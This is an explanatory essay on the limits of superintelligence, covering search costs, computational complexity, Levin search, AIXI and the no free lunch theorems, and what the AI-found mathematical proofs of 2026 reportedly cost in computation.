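# Limits on what intelligence can achieve: search costs and physical constraints

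## What kinds of limits could intelligence have?

A superintelligence is an AI system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually all tasks. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), describes a system that would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and would need perhaps a tenth of the time. A program that beats everyone at Go but can do nothing else is not a superintelligence.

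The idea of an "intelligence explosion" goes back at least to 1965, when I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity (quoted in Ord, 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*). Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, and Good expected an explosion to follow. Writers disagree about where this process would stop and what the last machine in the series would still be unable to do. Some think it could do almost anything that physics permits. Others hold that thinking is mostly search, that the computation it requires grows steeply as problems get larger, and that the physical world is slow and expensive to work in and hard to predict. How much harm a superintelligence could do, and how quickly, depends partly on which view is right.

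### Search and what it costs

Search means generating candidate solutions and testing them until one is good enough. The search space is the set of all candidates that a search might have to consider. The usual example is the travelling salesman problem, in which the goal is to find the shortest round trip that visits each city once, given the distances between the cities. Garey and Johnson (1979) work through a case with four cities in *Computers and Intractability*, a standard textbook on hard problems. Four cities allow only three different round trips, with lengths 27, 28 and 29 in this case, so the shortest is easy to find by hand.

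The problem size, n, is the number of cities. If direction and starting point make no difference, n cities allow (n−1)!/2 round trips, which is 181,440 for ten cities and about 6 × 10^16 for twenty. For a thousand cities, the number of orderings is far above 10^1000. Princeton's *6.6 Intractability*, a chapter from an algorithms course, compares this with the about 10^108 steps that all the electrons in the universe could perform if each were a supercomputer running for the life of the universe.

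Computer scientists classify methods by how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, n. A method takes polynomial time if the number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of n. Comparing every pair of names on a list of n names, for example, takes about n²/2 comparisons. A method takes exponential time if the number of steps is multiplied by a fixed factor each time n goes up by one. A lock with n on/off switches has 2^n settings, so each extra switch doubles the work of trying them all.

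The difference shows when computers get faster. Suppose a solver can just manage problems of size N, and then gets a million times more computing. If the cost grows as n², the new limit M satisfies M² = 10^6 × N², so M is 1,000 times N. If the cost grows as n³, M is 100 times N. If the cost grows as 2^n, then 2^M = 10^6 × 2^N, and M is N plus the base-2 logarithm of a million, which is just under 20. For a solver that starts at size 100, the results are these:

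| Cost of the method | Largest problem now | Largest problem with a million times more computing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| n² | 100 | 100,000 |
| n³ | 100 | 10,000 |
| 2^n | 100 | 120 |

A further millionfold increase in computing power would raise the largest problem the exponential solver can handle from size 120 to size 140. Garey and Johnson calculate that, at a million steps per second, an n³ method solves a problem of size 60 in about a fifth of a second, while a 2^n method needs 366 centuries.

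Besides faster hardware, a superintelligence might also find a better method. If a new method cuts the number of steps from 2^n to 2^(n/2), a machine that could solve problems of size 100 can solve problems of size 200 in the same time, which is a much bigger gain than the millionfold speed-up gave. Garey and Johnson observe that most exponential methods are variations on exhaustive search, whereas polynomial methods generally come from some deeper insight into the structure of the problem. A lot therefore depends on which problems have such structure.

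### P, NP and the worst case

The class P contains the problems that a polynomial-time method can solve, such as sorting a list or finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers (for 34 and 51 it is 17). The class NP contains the problems whose solutions a polynomial-time method can check, whether or not anyone knows a quick way to find them. Checking a solution can be far easier than finding it. In 1903 the mathematician F. N. Cole worked out 2^67 − 1 by hand on a blackboard in front of an audience, then multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 and got the same number. According to Princeton's retelling, Cole said that finding those two factors had taken him about three years of Sundays.

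Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P. It was still open on 3 December 2026, when Lance Fortnow explained it in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). His example is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can easily check a proposed group by looking at its 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying all the groups.

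A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, and so is the search for the largest group of mutual friends. To prove that a problem is NP-hard, researchers show that a quick procedure can turn any problem in NP into an instance of it. A fast method for one NP-hard problem would therefore give fast methods for everything in NP. Most experts think no such method exists, but nobody has proved it, and conjectures in this area can fail. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) reported that an OpenAI model refuted a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, in autumn 2026.

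An NP-hard problem may still be solvable in practice, because the label describes the worst case, the hardest instance of a given size, which may look nothing like the instances people need to solve. The simplex method, commonly used to plan production and transport, takes exponential time on some specially built examples but runs quickly on nearly everything else. Garey and Johnson thought in 1979 that few methods with such a bad worst case worked so well in practice. Princeton cites a later example, Chaff, a program by two undergraduates that solves many real satisfiability problems (finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true) with 10,000 variables, far too many to try every combination.

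One can also settle for less than the best answer. A heuristic is a rule that usually shortens a search without guaranteeing the best result, and for some problems there are methods that guarantee a result close to the best. For the traveling salesman problem with cities on a flat map, an algorithm by Sanjeev Arora finds a tour at most, say, 1% longer than the shortest. Other problems are hard even to approximate. For some of them, a fast method that always came within a factor of two of the best answer would prove that P equals NP. Fortnow points out that P and NP could be different while solvers still "work just fine on the problems we actually care about". P could also equal NP by way of an algorithm too slow for anyone to use.

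### Logical, computational, physical and practical limits

Search costs are one source of limits among several, and the differences matter because some limits can move and others cannot.

A logical limit means that no method exists, however much intelligence or computing is available. The best-known example, found by Alan Turing in 1936, is that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. If such a program H existed, one could write a program D that takes the text of a program and uses H to check whether that program stops when it runs on its own text. D then does the opposite, running forever if H outputs "stops" and stopping if H outputs "runs forever". When D runs on its own text, whatever H outputs about D is wrong, so H cannot exist.

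Turing's theorem may not be much of a hindrance in practice. The forum essay *What are the limits of superintelligence?* points out that the theorem rules out only a program that is right about every case. A program that is allowed to answer "don't know" can settle many cases, and software engineers already use such tools. An AI system that rewrites its own code would need to analyse only the particular programs it was considering, and could try a different design when the analysis got stuck.

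A computational limit applies when a method exists but requires too much computation. Listing every round trip through a thousand cities would reveal the shortest one, but it would take far too long. A better algorithm can shift the limit, sometimes by a lot, unless someone has proved that no better algorithm is possible.

Physical limits come from the laws of nature. Light takes at least three minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so after sending a command to a rover on Mars, a controller on Earth, however intelligent, could not see it respond for at least about six minutes. The laws of physics also limit how much computing a given amount of matter and energy can do.

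The most familiar limits are practical ones: time, materials, money and permission. A medical trial may have to follow patients for five years, and a new computer chip can't be used until it has been manufactured and installed. Many such delays are serial bottlenecks, steps that must finish before the next can start and that more thinking does not speed up. Practical limits are also the ones people most often push back, with a better instrument, a larger budget or a change in the law, but it is hard to judge in advance how far they can be pushed.

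Genewein and colleagues describe a superintelligence as "neither omniscient nor omnipotent" and list six fundamental limitations on it. They fall under the four kinds as follows:

| Limitation | What it covers | Kind of limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fundamental physics | The speed of light; the energy needed to erase information; ceilings on the speed of computation and on the information that a finite space can hold | Physical |
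| Real time | Experiments on weather, living things, economies or societies run at the speed of the world wherever simulation is too imprecise; large simulations take time too | Practical, partly physical |
| Physical manipulation | Some arrangements of matter are impossible with finite space and energy; building the others takes time, energy and materials | Physical and practical |
| Ignorance, observability and controllability | Incomplete knowledge and measurements of finite precision restrict prediction and control | Physical and practical |
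| Complexity theory | P versus NP and related questions, though the bounds often concern only the worst case | Computational |
| Logic | Turing's halting problem, and Gödel's theorem that any consistent, mechanically checkable set of axioms for arithmetic leaves some statements undecided | Logical |

The report cautions that these limitations do not make it easy to predict whether a superintelligence could do any particular thing, such as cure ageing, simulate a full human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate. None of the six rows settles any of these three cases. In theory, an ideal agent called AIXI, which no computer can run, sets an upper bound on intelligence in general, but Genewein and colleagues accept that real systems may run into other limits well before they reach bounds of this sort.

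### What people disagree about

Almost nobody in this debate denies that limits exist. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist who doubts that AI will improve itself without end, argued in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that even exponential improvements in computing cannot overcome computational complexity. He conceded that much of complexity theory concerns the worst case and that AI often gets by with heuristics, but argued that heuristics have limits too. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), a reply to Walsh, took the opposite view of where AI was heading but also accepted strict limits. It added the example of checkers, which no intelligence can play better than existing computers because they have completely solved the game.

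Some models of explosive growth in AI reach infinity on a definite date, though Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen in reality. Growth that starts out explosively usually flattens into an S-shaped curve. But it could flatten many orders of magnitude above the starting point, in which case the limit would make little difference to anyone living through the growth. A commenter on the forum essay about the limits of superintelligence similarly objected that the essay had shown convincingly that limits exist but had given no strong reason to think they lie in one place rather than another.

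One disagreement is about how far intelligence can exceed human ability. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) objects to picturing intelligence as a line from a mouse to Einstein, since nothing in physics puts Einstein at the end. It argues that an upper bound on how far anyone can optimise an algorithm need not stop machines from going well past him. Genewein and colleagues also think AI is unlikely to level off near human ability, at least if one counts large groups of AI systems working together. They reason that people can copy a digital mind exactly, memories included, run it faster on better hardware, and let thousands of copies share what each has learned.

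*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues for a lower limit. It claims that intelligence does not simply scale with computing power, because reliable information is limited, and that no AI system could collect the data alone, however powerful its computers, because this takes microscopes, satellites and a great deal of human effort. This is a good objection to the idea that an isolated AI could deduce everything from first principles. It has less force against a system that people have already connected to laboratories and the internet, and the paper predicts that AI will support the collective work of gathering information.

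The other disagreement is about whether the limits affect tasks that matter. A delivery company can accept a route 1% longer than the shortest one, so the NP-hardness of the travelling salesman problem is close to irrelevant to it. The limits may matter more in scientific discovery. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that even a superintelligence would have to form hypotheses from existing knowledge, wait for experiments that run at physical speed, and see most of its ideas fail, because the space of possible hypotheses is exponentially large. Running many experiments at once helps only up to a point, since the choice of the next experiment often depends on the result of the last. The strength of this argument depends on how many of those experiments better reasoning could make unnecessary, which nobody has established.

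## Is intelligence a kind of search?

Steep growth in the computation needed for search seriously limits an intelligent system only if the system works mostly by searching. Many early AI researchers believed that thinking works this way, and their critics used the same belief to predict that AI would stall.

### The combinatorial explosion

In 1972 the Science Research Council, which funded British university science, asked the mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view of AI. He spent two months on the survey, which the council printed with replies from other researchers as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill described twenty-five years of disappointment and singled out one general cause, the "failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion". British AI research lost much of its support for almost a decade.

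The explosion is in the number of ways to combine pieces of knowledge. If a theorem-proving program has 100 facts and the proof it needs is a sequence of ten of them, with repeats allowed, there are 100^10, or 10^20, sequences to try. With 1,000 facts there are 10^30, so a program that searches blindly gets slower as it learns more. Lighthill wrote that in theorem proving the explosion quickly cancelled out any advantage from faster computers. The programs that worked contained much human knowledge about one narrow subject. The best example was DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of molecules from mass-spectrometer readings. Lighthill saw this as a setback for AI because the intelligence had come from people.

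John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, answered in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that they usually called a device for reducing it a "heuristic". He admitted that some people had briefly expected too much from general-purpose heuristics for proving theorems.

Lighthill was right that blind search fails on large problems, but his forecasts were less accurate. He thought machine recognition of handwriting looked completely out of reach, but computers now do it routinely, using skills learned from examples.

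### The heuristic search hypothesis

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs, made search central to a theory of intelligence. In their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976), they proposed that an intelligent system solves problems by generating possible solutions and modifying them step by step until one passes a test. They called this the heuristic search hypothesis. They generalised it from twenty years of programs and psychological experiments, and did not claim to have proved it.

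On this account, a problem consists of a test for solutions and a generator of candidates. Chess has a simple test, checkmate, but nobody has a generator that produces only winning moves, so players generate plausible moves and look ahead. If every position leads to B others, looking D moves ahead means examining B^D positions. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead means examining 35^4, or about 1.5 million, positions. A player who considers only the three best-looking moves each time can look thirteen moves ahead by examining 3^13, or about 1.6 million. Newell and Simon reported that grandmasters seldom examine more than a hundred branches, while the programs of the day, which sometimes examined a million, played like competent amateurs.

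In "Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry: Symbols and Search" (1976), Allen Newell and Herbert Simon concluded that search is fundamental to problem solving but that the amount of search does not measure the amount of intelligence. Someone who solves AX + B = CX + D by trying one number after another searches a lot but shows little intelligence. With algebra, the same person could subtract CX and B from both sides and divide by A − C, without ever having to choose between alternatives.

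Their other example was a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners removed. Can 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, cover the remaining 62? They remarked that trying every arrangement would take superhuman patience. But the two missing corners have the same colour, and every domino covers one black and one white square, so the answer is no. Newell and Simon cautioned that the solver still had to think of looking at the colours, so the search may just have moved from the possible coverings to the possible ways of describing the problem.

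Brute-force search proved more effective in chess than some researchers had expected. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion while examining about 200 million positions a second, though it also relied on substantial chess knowledge from its programmers. Extensive search can achieve a lot when the rules are exact and each step takes little computation.

### Optimization power in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, suggested a way to put a number on what a search achieves in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Rank all the possible outcomes by how much the system prefers them, and count how many are at least as good as the one it obtained. Then:

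optimization power in bits = log2 (number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good)

A system that gets the single best of a million outcomes has exerted log2(1,000,000), or about 20 bits. One that gets any of the best thousand has exerted about 10. Each additional bit halves the number of outcomes that count as success and doubles the average number of random tries a blind searcher would need. In the travelling salesman problem with ten cities, finding the shortest of 181,440 round trips takes about 17 bits. With twenty cities it takes about 56 bits, and a blind searcher would need about 300 billion times as many tries.

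The measure depends on how small the target is, not on how much effort it took to hit. In the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, a reader compared writing ten million binary digits in which no two neighbours differ with writing ten million that play as a pleasant song. Only two of the 2^10,000,000 possible strings pass the first test, all zeros and all ones, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits. The song scores lower because far more strings would qualify, yet it is much harder to produce than the first string, which takes a few lines of code. Yudkowsky replied that the first task really would be harder for someone who could only submit random strings and learn whether they passed. It looks easy to people because they see the pattern at once, without noticing any effort.

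Another reader imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous bank account. This person can now bring about many unlikely outcomes but is no cleverer than before. Yudkowsky also distinguished intelligence from raw bits, defining it as "efficient cross-domain optimization".

One can describe any success as hitting a small target in a large space. In that sense, intelligence is obviously a kind of search, but this doesn't imply anything about how much computation it takes. A system needs exponential computation only if it finds the target by going through candidates.

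### Levin's universal search

In 1973 Leonid Levin, who discovered NP-completeness independently of Stephen Cook, published a search method that is in one sense the best possible. It works on any problem whose answers a computer can check quickly, such as finding the factors of a number. The method does not search among answers directly. It searches among programs that might produce the answer. Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, sets it out roughly as follows:

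1. Set a time budget of t = 2 steps.
2. Take every program whose length l, in bits, is at most log2(t), and run it for t × 2^(−l) steps.
3. Check whatever each program outputs. If an output solves the problem, stop.
4. Otherwise double t and go back to step 2.

A 10-bit program gets 1/1,024 of the budget, and an 11-bit program gets half that. The programs are encoded so that no program is the beginning of another, which ensures the shares never add up to more than the budget.

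Suppose the best program for the problem is l bits long and needs T steps, including the check. The search runs it for T steps once the budget reaches 2^l × T. Because the budget doubles each round, all the earlier rounds together take fewer steps than the last one, so the whole search takes 2^l × T steps to within a small factor. Since l does not change as the problem gets bigger, Levin's method is slower than the best program by a fixed factor, even if nobody has ever thought of that program. If P equals NP, Levin's method already finds solutions to NP problems in polynomial time.

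The trouble is the size of the fixed factor:

| Length of the best program | Factor by which Levin's search is slower |
| --- | --- |
| 10 bits | about 1,000 |
| 50 bits | about 10^15 |
| 100 bits | about 10^30 |
| 1,000 bits | about 10^301 |

Levin's search would need about three trillion times the age of the universe to solve a problem that a 100-bit program could solve in one second. A hundred bits is about a dozen typed characters, and most useful programs are far longer.

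Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, reduced the factor to 5. The method searches for proofs that one program does the same job as another within a given time, and uses most of its running time on the fastest program it has found so far. But it adds a one-off computation time that grows as 2 to the power of the length of the proof, and Hutter admits that the bounds on these constants are "tremendous".

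Levin doubts that the constant has to be so large. In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* (Levin, 2022), he notes that every bit wasted by a programming language doubles the search time, so the language must be very economical. He argues that human brains evolved for jumping about in trees yet can prove Fermat's Last Theorem, so they must contain some efficient and fairly universal method of guessing. He calls this only a feeling. It remains an open question whether every algorithm for such problems can be made ten times faster on infinitely many cases. Levin also observes that producing the great proofs is collective work that involves many people and a huge number of papers, which suggests that much of the efficiency may instead come from the papers.

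Ray Solomonoff made a proposal along those lines in 1985, which Chedid thinks deserves more attention. He suggested that a solver keep its old solutions and let new programs call them. Suppose the best program is 1,000 bits long and consists of five 200-bit parts, each of which solved an earlier problem. If the solver has a library of 1,024 old solutions, it can refer to each part in 10 bits, and the program shrinks to 50 bits. The slowdown falls from a factor of 10^301 to 10^15, which is still large, but the library has eliminated nearly all of the search.

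### AIXI

Hutter's AIXI applies similar ideas to an agent that has to act in a world it does not know. As Genewein and colleagues explain, the agent acts, receives an observation and a reward, and then acts again. AIXI treats every environment that a computer could simulate as a hypothesis. An environment whose shortest program is K bits long starts with a weight of about 2^(−K), so one that needs ten more bits starts out 1,024 times less likely. The agent adjusts the weights after every observation. It then considers its possible future actions and their results under all the hypotheses, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward.

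The score that AIXI maximises is also a proposed definition of machine intelligence:

score of an agent = the sum, over all environments, of 2^(−K) × the agent's expected total reward in that environment

No agent can have a higher score than AIXI. The score is a weighted average across environments, so a specialised agent can still do better than AIXI in a particular environment.

No computer can run AIXI, because finding the shortest program for every environment would require solving Turing's halting problem. Hutter describes a restricted, computable version that outperforms every agent limited to time t and length l, but it needs on the order of t × 2^l steps, so it has the same exponential factor as Levin's search.

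The obvious ways of approximating AIXI therefore require far too much computation to be practical, but other ways may require less. Genewein and colleagues cite theoretical work in which a good enough predictor could do most of what AIXI does, and they suggest that training a very large model to predict internet text may be a limited approximation to such a predictor. They add that the arguments for this are neither complete nor conclusive.

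### The no free lunch theorems

One group of theorems seems to imply that no search method can be better than any other. The standard setting, as in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, has a finite set of candidates, a finite set of possible scores, and a function f that gives each candidate a score. A search method picks a candidate, sees its score, and uses all the scores so far to pick the next candidate. It has no other information about f and never picks the same candidate twice.

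Take any two such methods, a and b, any number of tries m, and any way of grading the list of scores that a method has seen after m tries. The basic theorem is that, if f ranges over all possible functions from candidates to scores, then for every grade k:

number of functions on which a gets grade k = number of functions on which b gets grade k

Averaged over all functions, then, the cleverest method does exactly as well as picking candidates at random.

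A small case shows why. If there are three candidates and each can score 0 or 1, there are eight possible functions. If the first candidate scores 1, four of them remain possible. The second candidate scores 1 in two of these and 0 in the other two, and so does the third. The first result therefore doesn't help in choosing which candidate to try next. In larger cases, the same is true at every step.

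A sharper version of the theorem states exactly when the equality holds. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, by Igel and Toussaint, explains that if all the functions in a set are equally likely, all methods do equally well on average if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling any function's scores among the candidates always produces a function that is also in the set. Igel and Toussaint show that such sets are a negligible share of all possible sets. With eight candidates and two possible scores, for example, there are 256 functions and 2^256 (about 10^77) sets of functions, of which only 512 are closed under permutation.

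Problems that people care about are unlikely to have this property. In the travelling salesman problem, a small change to a good round trip often gives another fairly good one, so a method that makes small changes to a route can find better ones. If the lengths were shuffled at random among all the round trips, good routes would no longer resemble each other, and usually no real map would have those lengths.

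The theorems do require an assumption about which problems occur. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) points out that a method which beats random search on some functions must do correspondingly worse on the others, so anyone who recommends a method needs a reason to expect functions on which it does well. *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (2026) adds that the theorems constrain only average performance, and two methods can differ greatly on any particular function.

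The theorems therefore rule out a system that does well on every conceivable problem without assuming anything. Humans are not such a system, but they still do better than random guessing because the physical world has regularities. Newell and Simon had argued much the same thing informally in 1976, saying that no system could be more intelligent than any other if solutions were scattered at random.

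### How much can learned shortcuts replace?

A learned shortcut is a skill, stored by training or evolution, that gives an answer without a new search. For example, Newell and Simon had already described research suggesting that chess masters can look at so few branches because they recognise something like 50,000 patterns of pieces, each with moves that suit it.

Game-playing programs later made it possible to measure how much of a player's strength comes from search and how much from stored skill, because researchers can switch the search off. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program of 2017, had a neural network that proposed moves and judged positions, and a search that used the network to look ahead. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) reports an Elo rating of 5,185 for the full program. (On the Elo scale, a player with a 400-point lead should score about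 ten times as much as the opponent.) The network alone, playing the move it rated highest, had a rating of 3,055. The 2015 version of AlphaGo, which did search and had beaten the European champion 5–0, was only slightly stronger, at 3,144. So the network played at around professional level without search, but search added another 2,130 points, a gap at which the weaker side would expect to win about one game in 200,000.

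*Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (Ruoss et al., 2024) describes a network trained on 10 million chess games in which Stockfish, a conventional chess program, had evaluated the possible moves. Without looking ahead, the network reached a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster strength, in fast games against people on the website Lichess. It did much worse against other programs.

Language models combine the two in a similar way. They can answer immediately, or first write out a long chain of reasoning in which they try an approach, check it and start again. Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), in *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, made a model keep reasoning whenever it was about to stop, and its score on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 50% to 57%. But Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, found that models became less accurate as they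 reasoned for longer on some tasks, including simple counting questions with distracting details.

### Is training just search paid for in advance?

Someone who believes that intelligence is search can reasonably reply that these shortcuts themselves came from search. AlphaGo Zero's network learned from millions of games against itself, in which it searched before every move, and the chess network learned from the search program Stockfish. Animals evolved through hundreds of millions of years of trial and error. Genewein and colleagues likewise note that learning can be thought of as a search through possible models of the world, and planning as a search through possible futures.

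Much of this is right about where skill comes from, but it does not follow that the computation required must grow exponentially. Training a neural network usually means calculating which way to change each adjustable number to reduce the error, then moving all the numbers a little that way, rather than testing random settings. With a thousand adjustable numbers, there are 2^1000 combinations of "up" and "down", and one calculation finds a good one without trying the rest. If this is search, it is the kind that Newell and Simon found in algebra, where each step leads to the next with very little branching.

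Doing the work in advance can also reduce the total computation. Suppose that training takes C units of computation, that a trained system then uses s units to answer a question, and that a fresh search for each answer would use S. Training uses less computation overall once the number of questions exceeds C ÷ (S − s). If training takes a billion units, a fresh search 1,000 and a trained answer 1, this happens after about a million questions. Millions of copies of an AI system can use the results of one training run, whereas each human chess master has to learn the 50,000 patterns again.

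The reply is strongest for problems unlike any in training. Newell and Simon wrote that when a system's knowledge runs out, it faces large amounts of search until its knowledge applies again. Levin makes a similar point about people, who can solve new problems that evolution did not train their ancestors to solve. An AI system meant to make discoveries will often face such problems, so it matters how much new search a discovery takes.

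### What the AI proofs of 2026 cost to find

Open problems in mathematics are a fair test because no one already knows the answers. In 2026, AI systems solved several famous ones, and the companies published some of the costs.

A new algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem, refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The search that found it used less computation than any other on record for a result of its importance. According to Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input, using 14 million output tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words). Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation.

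An OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem from the 1970s about covering the lines of a network with loops so that each line belongs to exactly two of them. The prompt told the model to use up to 64 agents in parallel and to work for at least eight hours before considering giving up. The model needed less than an hour, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*. The prompt also said not to tell most agents which approach looked most promising, so that they would not all follow it, and to have other agents look for errors.

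This proof did involve some search in the ordinary sense. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, suspects that people had tried the natural version of the key step and moved on when it failed, while the AI kept trying small variations. But these were variations on a good idea, which Bloom traces back to at least a 1983 paper. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* similarly describes the proof as combining methods that people had tried before.

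The Navier–Stokes problem took far more work. The question is whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down, with the speed growing without limit in a finite time, even when the motion starts smoothly. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) confirms the figures reported in the press. The group that found the proof had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once and finished about 88 hours after OpenAI launched its first agents. The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion output tokens. Translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, took another 17 hours.

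OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost $6.5 million and the 14 million tokens for 3-SAT would cost $700. These comparisons are rough because both companies used internal models and have not published the running costs.

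The 10,000 agents also had guidance in their search. OpenAI's staff gave different groups different versions of the problem, some aiming at a proof and others at a disproof. Nearly 100 agents, working for about 50 hours, first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. The staff then moved agents over from other problems, showed them this solution, and passed the most useful ideas from group to group. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that the method, called forcing, came from the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster, alleged that OpenAI had learned of his approach to a related problem and adopted it, which OpenAI denies. OpenAI had also started the project after hearing a rumour that others had solved two of the Millennium problems. Even the news that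 a problem is solvable can save a lot of search, because people then know where to spend their effort.

Yudkowsky's measure gives a rough idea of how little blind search could achieve with these budgets. Suppose a proof is 10,000 tokens long, with only two reasonable ways to continue at each token. If just one of the 2^10,000 possible texts were a correct proof, finding it would take 10,000 bits of optimization. A budget of 14 million tokens is enough for 1,400 complete drafts, and choosing the best of 1,400 random drafts provides about 10 bits. A budget of 130 billion tokens is enough for 13 million drafts, or about 24 bits. Real problems have many correct proofs, which reduces the number of bits needed, but hardly enough to close a gap of this size. Nearly all of the optimization must have come from good ideas about what to try and from noticing early which partial attempts were worth continuing.

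For these problems, search was the smaller part of the work, though apparently a necessary one. It is much harder to tell whether that is true of open problems in general. The published costs cover only successes and exclude the cost of training the models. Bloom points out that companies are attacking many problems at once and reporting the ones they solve. He expects more conjectures to be settled with existing theory and patience, but thinks that these are probably a small proportion of all open problems, and that nobody knows in advance which ones they are.

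## Which search costs are proved, and which are only conjectured?

Several of the AI proofs of 2026 changed what is known about how much computation search requires. Proving that a problem is hard means ruling out every fast method, including those nobody has thought of, while proving that it is easy takes only one such method. Mathematicians have proved hardness for some problems, but for most of the searches that people care about, including the travelling salesman problem, it is still a conjecture.

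### Problems that no program can solve

Turing's halting theorem is the best-known proof of this kind. Henry Rice extended it in 1953. Rice's theorem covers every property of a program's behaviour (what it outputs for each input) that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program has it.

No checker can always tell whether a program will ever print the word "yes". If one could, we could use it to find out whether any program P stops, by writing a program Q that runs P silently and prints "yes" if P finishes. Q prints "yes" exactly when P stops, so the checker's answer for Q would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. The same argument applies to checking whether a program will ever delete a file or send an email.

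A superintelligence that runs on a computer is a program, so Rice's theorem applies to it. No general test can certify that an arbitrary program is safe, however intelligent the tester. In Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), Fortnow notes that people knew how most well-designed programs worked, or were supposed to work, despite Rice's theorem. He thinks neural networks are different because researchers can mostly see only their inputs and outputs.

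These theorems also depend on giving programs unlimited time. Anyone who only needs to know whether P stops within a billion steps can find out by running it for that many steps. The remaining question is whether a faster method exists.

### Problems that provably take exponential time

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that computers can solve strictly more problems when they have substantially more time, a result called the time hierarchy theorem. For example, some problems that can be solved in n³ steps, where n is the length of the input, can't be solved in n² steps by any method, and some that can be solved in about 2^n steps can't be solved in polynomial time.

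The proof is Turing's argument with a time limit added. Let D be a program that takes the text of another program, n characters long, and runs that program on its own text for up to 2^n steps. If the program answers "yes" or "no" in that time, D gives the opposite answer. Otherwise, D answers "no". Suppose a much faster program F gave the same answers as D in n³ steps. One can pad F with useless instructions until its text is so long that n³ is well below 2^n. Given this text, D would run F to the end and output the opposite of F's answer. F and D would then give different answers on the same text, so no such F exists.

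This argument holds whether or not P equals NP. D's problem is artificial, but some more natural problems are just as hard. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein studied chess on an n × n board, with more pieces as the board grows. They proved that no polynomial-time method can decide, for every position, whether White can force a win. The number of steps must grow at least as fast as 2^(n^c), for some fixed c above zero. Their proof shows how to build chess positions whose outcome matches the result of any given exponentially long computation, so a fast method for solving chess positions would also solve D's problem quickly.

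The proof requires games that can be extremely long, so Fraenkel and Lichtenstein left out the rule that lets players claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. With that rule, games are much shorter, and nobody has proved that the problem takes more than polynomial time.

Even where the theorem holds, it limits only perfect play as the board grows. Ordinary chess has a fixed board size, and a program can beat every human without playing perfectly. Its opponent would also need exponential computation to play perfectly, so neither side has to do all of that computation to win.

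### Searching a black box

Suppose one of N closed boxes contains a prize, and opening a box reveals only whether the prize is inside. Every unopened box is equally likely to contain it, so no strategy is better than opening the boxes in arbitrary order. This takes about N/2 tries on average and about N in the worst case.

A quantum computer can search with fewer queries. It assigns each candidate an amplitude, a number whose square is the probability of observing that candidate at the end. Every amplitude starts at 1/√N. In 1996 Lov Grover found a procedure in which each query initially raises the right candidate's amplitude by about 2/√N. After roughly 0.79 × √N queries, that amplitude is close to 1. With a million boxes, that is about 785 queries instead of half a million. Charles Bennett, Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani proved that no quantum method can improve on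 √N by more than a constant factor.

If the candidates are all possible n-bit keys, N is 2^n and the quantum search takes about 2^(n/2) queries, which is still exponential in n. A 128-bit key would need around 2^64 queries. Doubling the key length to 256 bits brings the number back up to 2^128.

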